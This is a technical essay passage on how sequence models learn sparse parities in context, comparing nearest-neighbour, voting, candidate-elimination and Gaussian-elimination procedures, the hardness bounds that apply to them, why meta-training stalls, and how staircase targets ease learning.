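A sequence model has to turn the examples in a prompt into a label in one forward pass, a single run through its layers with the weights frozen. For parities, it could do this in at least four ways: copy the label of the most similar example, take a vote over the labels of all the examples, rule out candidate sets of bits, or carry out Gaussian elimination. These procedures need very different numbers of examples, so a model's accuracy gives some evidence about which one it uses.

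### Copying one label, or letting all examples vote

The nearest-neighbour rule gets about 80% of labels right on ten bits with 139 examples, but it needs far more examples as the number of bits grows. With 20 bits there are about a million possible inputs, and only 20 of them differ from the new input in exactly one place. A prompt would need about 50,000 random examples to be likely to include one of these. Even then, for k = 3, that example's label differs from the new input's correct label 15% of the time.

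A vote uses every example and gives more weight to the informative ones. For a new input x and an example with input x′, a natural weight K is the average of χ_S(x)χ_S(x′) over all possible sets S. This is the share of sets that give x and x′ the same label, minus the share that give them different labels.

For k = 2, the weight depends only on the Hamming distance h, the number of positions where the two inputs differ. Let zᵢ = xᵢx′ᵢ, which is −1 at h positions and +1 at the other n − h, so the zᵢ add up to n − 2h. Squaring this sum gives n, from the squares of the individual terms, plus twice the sum of zᵢzⱼ over all pairs. The sum over pairs is therefore ((n − 2h)² − n)/2. Dividing by the number of pairs, n(n − 1)/2, gives

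K = ((n − 2h)² − n)/(n(n − 1)).

With n = 10, the weight is 1 at distance 0, 0.60 at distance 1, 0.29 at distance 2 and 0.07 at distance 3. It is negative at distances 4 and 5 (−0.07 and −0.11), so an example there counts as evidence for the opposite of its label. From distance 6 to 10 the values repeat in reverse. An example that differs in all ten places gets a weight of 1, because flipping both relevant bits leaves the label unchanged.

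To see how accurate the vote is, let M = C(n,k) be the number of possible sets. Averaged over random examples, the label times the weight is χ_S(x)/M, because the label is uncorrelated with every parity in K except the right one. The squared weight averages 1/M. With N examples, the signal is therefore N/M and the noise is about √(N/M), so the signal-to-noise ratio is also about √(N/M).

For n = 10, k = 2 and N = 140, the ratio is √(140/45), or 1.76. If the noise is roughly normal, the vote is right about 96% of the time. For n = 20 and k = 3, with N still 140, the ratio is 0.35 and the accuracy is 64%. Reaching 95% on the larger problem would take about 3,000 examples. The nearest-neighbour rule would get about 69% with that many.

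This vote is the prediction a model makes after one step of gradient descent on the squared loss, if the model has one coefficient for every candidate parity and all of them start at zero. The step makes each coefficient proportional to that parity's average correlation with the labels. There is some reason to expect attention to behave this way, because Park and colleagues cite proofs that the best single layer of linear attention for linear regression performs one step of a modified gradient descent.

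For parities, a layer of that kind also needs the products of the bits as features. *On the Role of Transformer Feed-Forward Layers in Nonlinear In-Context Learning* (2025) shows that one block with linear attention can solve a nonlinear task only if it has enough dimensions for all the features, although a deeper model can divide the computation among several layers. The vote needs 45 features for pairs among ten bits, which fit into a model of width 256. For triples among 20 bits it needs 1,140, which is more than that width.

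Ordinary softmax attention can vote without computing any products, because it weights each example by the exponential of its similarity to the query. But this weight is a mixture of parities of every size, and those of sizes other than k add noise. For n = 10 and k = 2, dividing the weight by three for each differing bit works well, giving roughly 83% accuracy with 140 examples.

### Ruling out candidates

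For n = 10 and k = 2, ten examples are nearly always enough to rule out all 44 wrong pairs. A network could test all the pairs in parallel by computing, for each one, the average of its prediction times the label. This average is exactly 1 for the right pair and close to 0 for a wrong one, where its standard deviation is about 0.085 with 140 examples.

The vote uses the same averages. It multiplies each one by the candidate's prediction for the new input and sums the results. On 20 bits with k = 3, the right set contributes a signal of 1, but the 1,139 wrong sets together add noise of almost 3. Ruling out candidates adds one non-linear step, which keeps only the candidate whose average is 1 before predicting. A wrong set's average rarely exceeds 0.35, so this step raises the accuracy from 64% to nearly 100% with the same examples. It also works when some labels are wrong, since flipping 10%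 of them lowers the right set's average only to about 0.8, still well above 0.35.

The network must compute an average for every candidate set, which is feasible for 1,140 sets but not for the 17 trillion sets of ten bits out of 100.

### Gaussian elimination in a stack of layers

Elimination can predict a new label without identifying S. When two inputs are added position by position modulo 2, their labels add modulo 2 as well. In the earlier example with n = 4, the inputs 0110 and 0101 had labels 1 and 0. They add up to 0011, so its label must be 1, which is correct for the hidden set {1, 3}. A model therefore only has to find examples that add up to the new input and then add their labels.

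Bhattamishra and colleagues suggest that transformers can't necessarily carry out Gaussian elimination, because they process their inputs in parallel and the algorithm "is not parallelizable". This explanation doesn't work for ten bits, where the textbook procedure takes only ten rounds, one for each position. In each round, attention finds the first unused example with a 1 in that position, and the feedforward part adds it, along with its label, to every later input that also has a 1 there. The new input goes through the same rounds. It ends up as all zeros, and the labels added to it along the way give the prediction. One or two layers per round should be enough, so the 24-layer transformers that failed in Park and colleagues' tests were probably deep enough.

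The textbook procedure is sequential, and for large n its number of rounds exceeds any fixed depth. But faster parallel methods exist for the same equations. László Csanky showed in 1976 how to solve n ordinary linear equations in about log² n parallel steps, and Ketan Mulmuley's 1987 algorithm for the rank of a matrix extended this to arithmetic modulo 2.

*Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2025) lets us translate this into layers. It studies idealised transformers that receive extra blank positions as working space and repeat a block of layers. If the number of repetitions grows as a power of log n, these models can solve exactly the problems that threshold circuits of the same depth can solve. Repeating the block about log² n times is therefore enough to solve linear equations modulo 2.

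A standard transformer has a fixed number of layers. *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2022) proves that constant-depth threshold circuits can simulate such a model if its numerical precision grows only logarithmically with the length of the input. Complexity theorists don't expect such circuits to solve linear equations modulo 2 for every n, but nobody has proved they can't.

A similar phrase in this literature refers to a different problem. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025) lists "solving linear equalities" among the tasks that even transformers of logarithmic depth can't express, unless every efficient computation can be made highly parallel. The standard problem of that name asks for a solution without negative entries. The phrase can't mean solving ordinary systems of equations, because fast parallel methods exist for those.

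### Which procedure do trained models use?

The table gives the calculated accuracy of each procedure. In the last column, the procedure is set up for two-bit parities, but the labels in the prompt come from a three-bit parity.

| Procedure | n = 10, k = 2, 10 examples | n = 10, k = 2, 140 examples | n = 20, k = 3, 140 examples | n = 10, set up for k = 2, tested on k = 3, 140 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
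| Nearest neighbour | 59% | 79% | 57% | 70% |
| Weighted vote | about 67% | 96% | 64% | 50% |
| Ruling out candidates | 99% | nearly 100% | nearly 100% | no candidate fits |
| Gaussian elimination | 81% | nearly 100% | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |

When k = 2, high accuracy at the end of a long prompt is weak evidence of how a model computes its answers. Kim and colleagues counted a parity task as learned when accuracy on the last input, after 119 examples, passed 95%. The weighted vote reaches about 95% with that many examples, so their models could have used a vote to succeed on two-bit parities.

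Their results for k = 3 are more informative. With 119 examples of ten bits, the vote would be right only 84% of the time and the nearest-neighbour rule 69%, yet the transformer passed 95% after mixed training, so it must have used a better method. It could have used elimination, ruled out candidates, or fitted all 120 coefficients by least squares, which is a more thorough version of the vote and can be done with many gradient steps. Such a fit would be right almost every time on this problem. On 20 bits it would do hardly better than the simple vote, because 140 examples can't determine 1,140 coefficients. A model that predicted three-bit parities of 20 bits directly and accurately would therefore have to use something other than regression.

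Looking inside a model could give more direct evidence of what it computes, but so far such evidence exists only for tasks other than parities. Bhattamishra and colleagues took GPT-2 XL, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, froze its weights and trained only new input and output layers on prompts labelled by the nearest-neighbour rule. They consistently found eight to ten attention heads that placed more than half of their attention on the label of the nearest example. So a model trained on text contains parts that can carry out this rule. But the task required the rule, and the experiment doesn't show that models use it for parities.

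*Bayesian Wind Tunnels for Model Selection* (2026) trains transformers on synthetic tasks whose exact Bayesian answer is known, and checks how closely the model's probabilities follow it. This method could be adapted to parities. If parities are drawn uniformly, the exact probability of a label is the share of the surviving sets that predict it. A model that rules out candidates should match this probability after every example, including the first few, where the procedures differ most.

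Another approach is to design the data so that similarity gives the wrong answer. In *Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen* (2026), nearest neighbours and several other similarity-based methods provably score 0% on an XOR pattern left out of training, while a two-layer transformer recovered the rule in 47 of 60 runs. That transformer learned by updating its weights, but the examples in a prompt could be chosen in the same way. If every example close to the new input differs from it in exactly one relevant bit, the nearest-neighbour rule is always wrong, but elimination is unaffected.

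### What the hardness theorem covers

The lower bound of order nᵏ applies to a learner that gets information about S only through averages, such as the gradients in ordinary training. *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought* (2024) states its version of the theorem for a model that processes each example separately and never compares one with another. This is the condition that matters most for prompts. The paper notes that faster methods, such as Gaussian elimination, exist if a learner may combine the data freely.

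A sequence model combines the examples in its prompt. Its weights are frozen, so it doesn't have to learn S from gradients, and its forward pass can compute any function of the examples that the architecture can express. These functions include ruling out candidates and Gaussian elimination. The bound on gradient descent therefore doesn't limit what a frozen model can do with a prompt.

The same paper points out that, counterintuitively, parity may become harder for gradient-based training as the number of samples grows. With more samples, the averaged gradient comes closer to the population gradient, which contains almost no information about S. In a prompt, by contrast, extra examples can only add information, although a model may fail to use it.

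The bound becomes relevant again if the forward pass imitates gradient descent. Bhattamishra and colleagues make this point, and the weighted vote illustrates it, because the vote needs on the order of nᵏ examples. But this can't explain the failures on ten bits, where nᵏ is only 100 and the prompts contained 139 labelled examples, enough for the vote to reach about 96%.

The bound does not rule out success in meta-training, even though meta-training uses gradient descent. The theorem concerns a target drawn at random from a large class and hidden during the run. Meta-training has only one target, the function that maps a whole prompt to the correct label. S changes from prompt to prompt, but the examples reveal it each time. With a single target, the average squared correlation C in Abbe and Sandon's formula equals 1, so the formula gives no useful limit.

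Meta-training may still be very hard. A proof that it is would have to depend on the architecture and its starting weights, as Shoshani and Shamir's theorem about the parity of one fixed set does.

### What meta-training costs

A full run by Park and colleagues used 32 million prompts with 140 examples each, or about 4.5 billion labelled examples. The 45 two-bit parities and 1,024 ten-bit inputs make only 46,080 combinations, so each appeared almost 100,000 times on average. If a separate feedforward network can learn each parity from 139 examples, as in Bhattamishra and colleagues' test, learning all 45 takes 6,255 examples.

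The number of training examples needed depends heavily on how the model is trained. In Kim and colleagues' runs with six tasks, the transformer learned two-bit parities after about 3.8 million parity examples, over a thousand times fewer than in a full run by Park and colleagues, though it also needed five times as many examples from the other tasks. The total is still far more than 6,255, so meta-training doesn't save data overall on this problem. It does make the trained model fast, because each new prompt takes only one forward pass.

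Meta-training also gives the model information about the kind of function it will have to learn. Specifying an arbitrary yes-or-no function of ten bits takes 1,024 bits of information, one for each input. If the function is known to be a parity of two of those ten bits, specifying it takes only about 5.5 bits. A new feedforward network lacks this information, while subset search gets n, k and the function class from its programmer. It is therefore fairer to compare an in-context learner with subset search than with a network trained from scratch.

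### Noisy labels and the size of the forward pass

Even where the bound on averages doesn't apply, a model is limited by the amount of computation in a forward pass. A network of 10 million weights, such as Park and colleagues' 12-layer models, does very roughly 10¹¹ arithmetic operations on a prompt of 1,000 examples.

Suppose n = 500 and k = 10, with 10% of the labels flipped. There are about 2.5 × 10²⁰ possible sets, and 1,000 noisy labels contain more than enough information to identify the right one. But testing every set on a single example would take over a billion times more operations than the forward pass performs. Elimination would need only about 10⁸ operations if the labels were clean, but with this much noise it would almost never get the 500 correct equations it needs.

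A cleverer method could exist, but it would contradict the conjecture that noisy parity is hard. If models whose size grew only polynomially with n could solve noisy parity for growing k, their forward pass would be a fast algorithm for the problem, which the conjecture rules out. Long meta-training doesn't obviously change this, but it could produce weights for a particular n that no programmer would find. The argument therefore depends on a stronger form of the conjecture that also rules out small circuits designed separately for each n. Cryptographers often make such assumptions.

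None of this applies when k is small. With n = 20 and k = 3, a model can compute all 1,140 averages, which still identify the right set when 10% of the labels are wrong.

### Related problems where prompts beat gradient-like methods

Theorists have proved that in-context learners can need fewer examples than any CSQ learner for another kind of hidden structure, the single-index model. In this model, the input x is a vector of n independent Gaussian numbers, and z is its projection onto a hidden direction β. The label is σ(z) for some function σ, often with a little noise added. A learner has to find β, much as a parity learner has to find S.

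Two numbers describe how hard this is. The information exponent is the lowest degree of a polynomial in z, with average zero, that correlates with the label. The generative exponent is the lowest information exponent that applying a function to the label can produce. For example, let the label be y = z³ − 3z. The average of yz is 3 − 3 = 0, and no polynomial of degree 1 or 2 correlates with y, so the information exponent is 3. But the average of y³z is 324. The cubed label therefore correlates with z itself, which reveals the direction, so the generative exponent is 1.

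*Nonlinear transformers can perform inference-time feature learning* (Nishikawa, Song and colleagues, 2025) proves that a simplified one-layer transformer can exploit this. Softmax attention takes exponentials of quantities that include the labels, which transforms the labels much as cubing does. After pretraining, the model can extract β from a new prompt with its weights frozen, which is known as inference-time or test-time feature learning.

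Oh, Huang and Suzuki (2025), in *Mamba Can Learn Low-Dimensional Targets In-Context via Test-Time Feature Learning*, prove a similar result for a simplified one-layer Mamba. The model's gate, which controls how much of each example enters the state, transforms the labels. Both papers build on *Pretrained transformer efficiently learns low-dimensional target functions in-context* (2024), which studied a transformer with linear attention.

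In all three papers, the hidden directions lie in a subspace of dimension r that is the same for every prompt, and r can be much smaller than n. The table gives Oh and colleagues' comparison of how the required amounts of data grow. Each stated exponent is correct up to a constant factor.

| Method | Pretraining | Examples for a new task |
|---|---|---|
| Kernel methods, which use fixed features | none | n to the degree of σ |
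| CSQ learners | none | n to the information exponent |
| SQ learners | none | n to the generative exponent |
| Linear attention | n to the information exponent | r to the degree of σ |
| Softmax attention (Nishikawa and colleagues) | n to the information exponent | r to the generative exponent |
| Mamba (Oh and colleagues) | n to the generative exponent | r to the generative exponent |

Experiments with larger models support the same conclusion. Nishikawa and colleagues trained a six-layer GPT-2 model on the function z³ − 3z. The number of examples it needed in the prompt grew roughly as n^1.15, compared with limits of n^1.5 for CSQ learners and n³ for kernel methods. Oh and colleagues trained a 12-layer Mamba and a six-layer transformer on the same function, up to scaling, with n = 32 and r = 8. Both had lower error than a kernel method that was given the right subspace. When the pretraining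 prompts had 16 examples instead of 64, the transformer got much worse but Mamba did not.

The theorem for Mamba requires much longer pretraining prompts than these experiments used. Their length must grow at least as fast as n⁸, which is about a trillion for n = 32.

These results don't carry over to parities, because the advantage over CSQ learners comes from transforming the labels. A parity label is either +1 or −1, and cubing it changes nothing. The same lower bound therefore applies to CSQ and SQ learners, so softmax attention and Mamba's gate gain no advantage here from transforming the labels.

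Pretraining also can't narrow the search to a smaller subspace in the parity experiments, because S is drawn from all n positions. If the relevant pair always came from the same five of ten positions, a model could learn those five during pretraining and have only ten candidate pairs to consider instead of 45.

Single-index targets also tolerate more error than parities, because even a rough estimate of β is useful. The theorems guarantee only that a particular average-based mechanism works. They don't establish whether a trained model could rule out candidates or carry out Gaussian elimination, the two procedures that would let it learn parities from far fewer than nᵏ examples.

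Two further papers show how much depends on the details of the learner. The method in *Test time training enhances in-context learning of nonlinear functions* (2025) also needs fewer examples than CSQ learners, but it fine-tunes part of the network on each prompt, so the weights aren't frozen. *In-context Learning of Single-index Targets* (2026) compares a learner with fixed features to one that applies attention to the raw inputs and then learns a non-linear readout. The learner with attention usually reached low error after fewer pretraining prompts. But when the pool of training tasks was small and pretraining was long enough, the learner with fixed features could memorise those tasks more accurately. The pool is also small in the ten-bit parity experiments, which have only 45 possible tasks.

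## Why does meta-training on parity prompts stall, and what gets it going?

A transformer can represent a procedure that finds two relevant bits from the examples in a prompt, and no theorem rules out learning such a procedure through meta-training. But training on parity prompts alone made no visible progress in a million steps.

### The best guess without the examples

Kim and colleagues found that a stuck model does slightly better than chance. On parities of two bits out of ten, its accuracy stays at about 55%, the most any model can achieve from the new input alone.

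Suppose the new input contains a ones. A pair of positions gives the label 1 if it combines a one with a zero, and a(10 − a) of the 45 pairs do so. Without any information about S, the best guess is the label that more pairs give:

| Ones in the new input | Number of such inputs | Pairs that give label 1 | Best guess | Pairs for which it is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 10 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 45 |
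| 1 or 9 | 20 | 9 | 0 | 36 |
| 2 or 8 | 90 | 16 | 0 | 29 |
| 3 or 7 | 240 | 21 | 0 | 24 |
| 4 or 6 | 420 | 24 | 1 | 24 |
| 5 | 252 | 25 | 1 | 25 |

Multiplying the second column by the last and summing the products gives 25,560 correct answers among the 46,080 combinations of an input and a pair, or 55.5%. The same calculation for three-bit parities gives 52.9%. But even with the best possible probabilities, a model that ignores the examples has a loss only 1.7% below that of a coin flip when k = 2.

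Kim and colleagues found that the model's output barely differed from this best guess until the plateau ended. When they mixed two tasks, such as linear regression and two-bit parity, the model used the examples only to tell which task a prompt came from, then gave the best guess for that task as a whole.

Not all of the failures from 2023 were of this kind. Bhattamishra and colleagues measured 53.7% for their transformer, which is close to the 55.5% expected from the guess that needs no examples, given a sampling error of about 1.4 points. But DSS and RetNet, at 49.7% and 48.7%, had probably not learned even that guess.

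### Near-zero gradients and uncorrelated functions

Bhattamishra and colleagues also tracked the gradients of their transformer. On two-bit parities, the average gradient of the attention and feedforward weights fell almost to zero within a few steps, while on conjunctions it stayed larger. Small gradients keep any network on a plateau, so this result describes the stall without identifying its cause.

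They then found that the average correlation between two functions from a class was a better predictor of how hard the class is to learn from prompts than the class's size or VC dimension, a standard measure of how many different labellings a class can produce. Neither size nor VC dimension predicts the difficulty. On a scale where 100 means perfect agreement, the average correlation is 95 for conjunctions, about 51 for somewhat more complex formulas, 21 for majority functions and about 0.1 for two-bit parities.

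Bhattamishra and colleagues have reservations about this measure because it assumes uniform inputs, while for some classes they trained on inputs chosen to balance the labels. On uniform inputs, a typical conjunction almost always outputs 0, so any two of them agree on nearly every input. Integer halfspaces, which output the sign of a weighted sum with small whole-number weights, are also a clear exception in their results. They score 0.1 as well, yet the transformer reached 86.4% on them.

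Some algebra shows why the measure fails there. Let f and g be two functions drawn independently from the class, with labels +1 and −1. Then

E_f,g E_x[f(x) g(x)] = E_x[(E_f f(x))²].

The right-hand side is large when most functions in the class give the same label to a given input. The measure therefore reflects how well a model can guess without any examples, and has no bearing on how easily it can learn to use them, which is the step where parity training stalls. (By this formula two-bit parities of ten bits should score 2.2, because two draws give the same parity once in 45. The published figure, 0.08, fits only pairs of different parities.)

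Crude use of the examples improves accuracy sooner on halfspaces than on parities. A simple averaging rule, which weights each bit by its average correlation with the labels, is right 81.7% of the time on halfspaces but only 48.5% of the time on two-bit parities, because no single bit correlates with a parity.

Attention meets the same obstacle. Consider one idealised attention head that compares the new input x with every example. It weights each example by e^(βs), where s is the number of matching bits minus the number of differing bits, and β is a strength that starts near zero and grows if training rewards it. With many random examples, the head's weighted average of the labels is

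χ_S(x) (tanh β)ᵏ.

Each relevant position contributes a factor of tanh β to the output, and the irrelevant positions cancel. For small β, tanh β is close to β, so the output for a parity of k bits has a magnitude of about βᵏ. At β = 0.1, this is about 0.1 for one bit, 0.01 for two and 0.001 for three. Increasing β slightly from zero therefore improves the prediction to first order when k = 1, but has no first-order effect when k is 2 or more.

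The relevant weights in ordinary training grow slowly for much the same reason, since each grows quickly only when the others are large. The calculation also fits the mixed runs by Kim and colleagues, in which three-bit parities took longer than two-bit parities for every number of tasks. But it covers only a single head that already connects each label to its input and does not predict how long a full transformer will stall.

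### Is the problem beyond a transformer's capacity?

Michael Hahn proved in 2020, for two formal models of attention, that no transformer can compute the parity of strings of every length. David Chiang and Peter Cholak later got around this limit with layer normalisation, which rescales the network's activations. *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* (2024) gives a different reason why string parity is hard. Weights that compute a highly sensitive function must lie in a very steep minimum, where tiny changes to the weights sharply increase the loss. For string parity the minimum gets steeper as the strings get longer, while for the majority function its steepness hardly changes.

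In these results, every bit is a separate token (one item in the sequence), and flipping any one of them must change the output. In the parity prompts, all ten bits of an input form a single token, so a feedforward layer can combine them directly. A longer prompt contains more examples, but the number of relevant bits stays the same.

A prompt with 139 labelled examples and a new input has 1,539 binary entries. If a learner picks the pair of bits that best fits the examples, its answer normally changes only when one of the two relevant bits of the new input is flipped. Flipping an entry in one example leaves 138 others that identify the same pair. The average sensitivity is therefore about 2, compared with 1,539 for the parity of all the entries. Lintilhac and Shaikh similarly connect the curvature of the loss to a function's degree, and a two-bit parity has a degree of only 2.

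Transformers in ordinary training learned a four-bit parity but struggled with the parity of all the bits, even when each bit was its own token. Bhattamishra and colleagues found the same contrast in a single model trained on both tasks. Its accuracy on new strings was nearly 100% for the four-bit parity and 50% for the parity of all the bits.

The mixed runs by Kim and colleagues show that the transformer had enough capacity to solve the problem for ten-bit prompts, since only the training tasks differed between the runs that failed and those that succeeded.

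### Prompts that reveal the hidden set

Bhattamishra and colleagues also got meta-training to work without adding another task, by starting each prompt with a teaching sequence, the shortest list of labelled examples that fits only one function in the class. For a k-sparse parity, this sequence has one example for each relevant bit. With n = 10 and S = {2, 4}, it is 0100000000 and 0001000000, both with label 1. Right after the sequence, the transformer's accuracy on new inputs was perfect.

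The labels in such a sequence are always 1, so the model doesn't need them. It can add up the first k inputs, which gives a vector with a 1 at each position in S. It can then count how many of those positions hold a 1 in the new input and output whether the count is odd. This shows that a transformer can learn to compute a parity whose relevant bits change from prompt to prompt. Training on ordinary parity prompts fails because the model doesn't learn to extract S from random examples.

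A model that has learned to use only one example also gains far more from teaching examples than from random ones. If M pairs remain equally likely, the best prediction explains 1/M of the label's variance, because different parities are uncorrelated. Without examples, this share is 1/45. One random example rules out about half of the pairs, which raises the share to about 1/22. The first teaching example leaves only nine pairs, which raises the share to 1/9, and the second identifies S.

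A transformer that learns to find parities from teaching sequences may not be able to find them from random examples. On conjunctions, a transformer trained only on prompts with teaching sequences did badly without them, while one trained only on random examples could not use a teaching sequence. A transformer trained on an equal mixture of the two kinds of prompt handled both. It is an open question whether such a mixture would teach a transformer to find parities from random examples.

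### A head start from other tasks

A transformer can learn from parity prompts alone if it starts from suitable weights. Kim and colleagues trained transformers on a single regression task and saved the weights as each model left its plateau, after 7,000 steps for sparse linear regression, 12,000 for quadratic regression and 19,000 for linear regression. They then continued training on one of the other tasks alone. The plateau on the second task was shorter, including when that task was learning parities of two or three bits, so the model does not need to see both tasks at once.

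Kim and colleagues conclude that the tasks share some structure, that training stalls while the model learns this structure, and that a variety of tasks makes it easier to learn. They tested one candidate, the induction head, a circuit spread over two attention layers that finds an earlier occurrence of the current item and copies what followed it. In their retrieval task, a prompt lists keys with their values and then repeats one of the keys, and the model has to output its value. Pretraining on retrieval with yes-or-no keys and values took 105,000 steps to get past the plateau, but it did not significantly shorten the plateaus of the other tasks.

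This result also counts against a simpler explanation, that the model stalls because it hasn't learned to connect each label with its input, which sits at a separate position in the prompt. In *Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent* (2022), a two-layer attention model that learned regression from such prompts improved abruptly only after its first layer had started to combine neighbouring tokens. *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers* (2023) calls this step token binding and finds it in the first layers of several trained transformers. The first layer of an induction head does the same thing, so a model that has learned retrieval should already bind tokens. Binding may be necessary for learning parities, but it can't be all that is missing.

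Retrieval may not help because it rewards only exact matches. In a parity prompt with 119 examples, the new input matches an earlier one about 11% of the time. Copying the earlier label in those cases would lower the average loss over the whole prompt by about 6%, but Kim and colleagues count a plateau as over only when the loss has fallen by 20%. Regression rewards a graded comparison, in which examples that partly resemble the new input also contribute. In the idealised attention head, this would raise β to a level where parity labels produce a useful gradient.

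This explanation works only if the pretrained model recognises each key as a whole. A retrieval head that compared inputs bit by bit would also find near matches, and copying the label of the nearest one is right almost 80% of the time on two-bit parities. The model could have learned to recognise whole keys, because all the retrieval prompts use the same pool of 1,024 keys, but nobody has checked whether it did.

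The results for pairs of tasks suggest that variety itself helps, even without an easier task. Kim and colleagues report that two-bit parity trained with one other task leaves the plateau after 26,500 steps on average. That average covers five possible partners, including three-bit parity. If it includes every run, two-bit and three-bit parity trained together left the plateau within 132,500 steps on average (five times 26,500), although neither did so alone in a million. Neither parity gives the idealised head a first-order signal, so the first-order calculation can't explain why they help each other.

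Kim and colleagues reproduced the benefit of variety in a much simpler setting, an ordinary network with one hidden layer and no prompts. The network had to learn 15 outputs that all depended on the same ten hidden features. Its plateau was much shorter when the outputs combined these features in clearly different ways. The researchers suggest that such outputs each give different information about the shared features, making the features easier to find.

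Long plateaus also occur when the candidate functions are very few and easy to tell apart. In one language task, each question consists of four words, and the answer is always the word in the same position. Five solved questions show which position it is. There are only four possible positions, yet a transformer training on this task alone stayed on its plateau for more than 180,000 steps. Adding a version with two words per question shortened the plateau to 3,200 steps.

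The benefit is not always mutual. Training on prompts generated by random automata (simple machines that produce strings) shortened the plateau of quadratic regression, but training on quadratic regression did not shorten the plateau of the automata task. Kim and colleagues could not identify a structure that the tasks share. If one exists, it either differs between pairs of tasks or is not all that some tasks require.

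### Why does Mamba need no second task?

The best explanation for these results is that a transformer usually starts from weights at which parity prompts give it almost no useful gradient, and that training on other tasks moves it to a better starting point. Mamba learns from parity prompts alone, but it still has a plateau, which became shorter when Kim and colleagues added linear regression. The two architectures therefore differ in how long the plateau lasts.

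The success of S4-Mamba rules out input-dependent updates as the reason. In the hybrids that Park and colleagues tested, a single Mamba block in front helped a transformer more than several blocks placed after attention, which suggests that placement matters more than the number of blocks. But the models with a Mamba block in front also omitted the usual positional encoding, so the comparison can't separate the effect of placement from the effect of that omission.

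That leaves recurrence, the short convolution and gating, in which the network multiplies one signal by another. Recurrence seems the least likely to help by itself, because in these prompts it runs from one example to the next, not from bit to bit. LSTMs, which have both recurrence and gates, stayed near chance.

Mamba's success doesn't come from a general ability to compute parities of strings either, since it can't do this for long strings. Khavari, Shakerinava and colleagues (2025) prove in *Parity Requires Unified Input Dependence and Negative Eigenvalues in SSMs* that adding layers of S4D, a state-space model with fixed updates, does not remove this limit. One difficult case is a string that repeats 01. The correct answer flips after every repetition, but Mamba's state eventually stops changing. In their experiments, two-layer Mamba models reached 100% accuracy on strings of eight bits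 and 50% on longer ones.

The convolution could help by mixing each position with the few positions before it, so a label can pick up information from its own input at the first step. A transformer has to learn this connection through attention. This difference would explain why a Mamba block helps most at the start of the network.

Learning where to attend can take up most of a plateau, as Gopalani and Hu (2025) showed in *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*. They trained a one-layer transformer to add neighbouring numbers in a list of 16, modulo 17. Attention moved gradually towards the right positions while the loss was still flat. Multiplying the attention on those positions by ten shortened the plateau, and reducing it lengthened the plateau. Starting with trained attention weights and embeddings made training much faster and almost removed the plateau, while starting with trained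 feedforward weights did not help. Repeating these interventions on parity prompts would test whether attention is the bottleneck there too.

Prompt length may matter for the same reason. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026), models learned to predict cellular automata, grids of cells that change according to fixed local rules. As the sequences got longer, the plateau first shortened, because they contained more information, and then lengthened. Parity prompts with 140 examples have 280 positions, although about ten examples are enough to identify a pair. Mamba's short convolution covers the same few neighbouring positions however long the prompt is, so long prompts might slow a transformer's training more than Mamba's.

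Binding alone can't explain Mamba's advantage, because retrieval pretraining should also teach binding, yet it didn't help the transformer. Gating is another possible explanation, since a gate multiplies signals and a parity is a product. Oh and colleagues prove that gating lets a simplified Mamba extract a hidden direction from a prompt, but their model already receives the products of all pairs of inputs. The theorem doesn't explain how Mamba would find the right product without being given them. They also don't explain why Mamba did better than a transformer in their experiments when pretraining prompts were short.

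The hardest result to explain is that S4-Mamba succeeded and Hyena did not. A recurrence with fixed updates is mathematically a long convolution, so both models combine long convolutions with gating. Park and colleagues trained S4-Mamba, while Bhattamishra and colleagues trained Hyena with their own settings. The difference could come from how the models arrange these parts or from how the two teams trained them. Park and colleagues leave open which component is responsible.

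## How do intermediate steps and easier examples change the problem?

A sparse parity is hard for gradient descent because no smaller set of relevant bits correlates with the label. If the problem contains even a weak signal about one bit, a learner can find that bit first and use it to find the next. The signal can come from the target function, the inputs, or labels on intermediate steps.

### Targets that add one bit at a time

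Consider two functions of the same three hidden bits:

x₁x₂x₃ and x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃.

Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2022), in *The merged-staircase property*, use this pair of functions to show how much the lower-order terms help. A method that only combines fixed features needs on the order of n³ examples for either function. A trained network can learn the second, but not the first, from about n examples.

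The second function has a term in x₁ alone, which the parity lacks, so the average of the label times x₁ is 1 and the gradient singles out x₁ immediately. The average of the label times x₂ is 0, but once the hidden units respond to x₁, the derivative for the weight on x₂ contains the product x₁x₂, which correlates with the second term. When the units respond to both bits, the gradient singles out x₃ through the third term in the same way.

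*The staircase property* (Abbe, Boix-Adsera and colleagues, 2021) introduced the idea for functions whose terms form such a chain, and the 2022 paper generalises it. A function has the merged-staircase property if its parity terms can be ordered so that each adds at most one new bit. The 2022 paper proves that very wide networks with one hidden layer that see each example once can learn a function of a fixed number of bits from on the order of n examples only if the function has this property. The property is also sufficient, except for rare combinations of coefficients.

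The leap of a function measures how far it is from a staircase. It is the smallest number L for which some ordering of the terms adds at most L new bits at a time. In *SGD learning on neural networks* (Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz, 2023), the main conjecture is that training with one fresh example per step takes about n^(L − 1) steps, or about n if L is 1:

| Target | Leap | Steps |
|---|---|---|
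| x₁x₂x₃ | 3 | n² |
| x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ | 1 | n |
| x₁x₂x₃x₄x₅x₆ | 6 | n⁵ |
| x₁x₂x₃ + x₁x₂x₃x₄x₅x₆ | 3 | n² |

The last two rows show that a single intermediate term can greatly reduce the number of steps. The paper proves a version of the conjecture only for certain functions of Gaussian inputs, with a modified training procedure. For bits, the evidence is a matching lower bound for CSQ learners and some experiments. In one experiment, a network with 300 hidden units learned a sum of four parities on 1, 5, 9 and 14 of 100 bits, with each set of bits containing the previous one. The loss fell in stages as the network found each new group of bits, the largest of which had five bits. By the same formula, the 14-bit parity alone would take on the order of 100¹³ steps.

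These counts assume fresh examples. The paper conjectures that about n^(L/2) examples are enough when training reuses its data and L is at least 2. For n = 50 and k = 3, that is about 350 examples, ignoring constants, which is compatible with Edelman and colleagues' networks succeeding on 1,000 to 2,000.

### Biased inputs and curricula

A parity acquires lower-order terms if the input bits are biased. Suppose each bit has an average of ½, as in the earlier example where relevant bits correlated with the label, and let zᵢ = xᵢ − ½, so that zᵢ has an average of zero. Then

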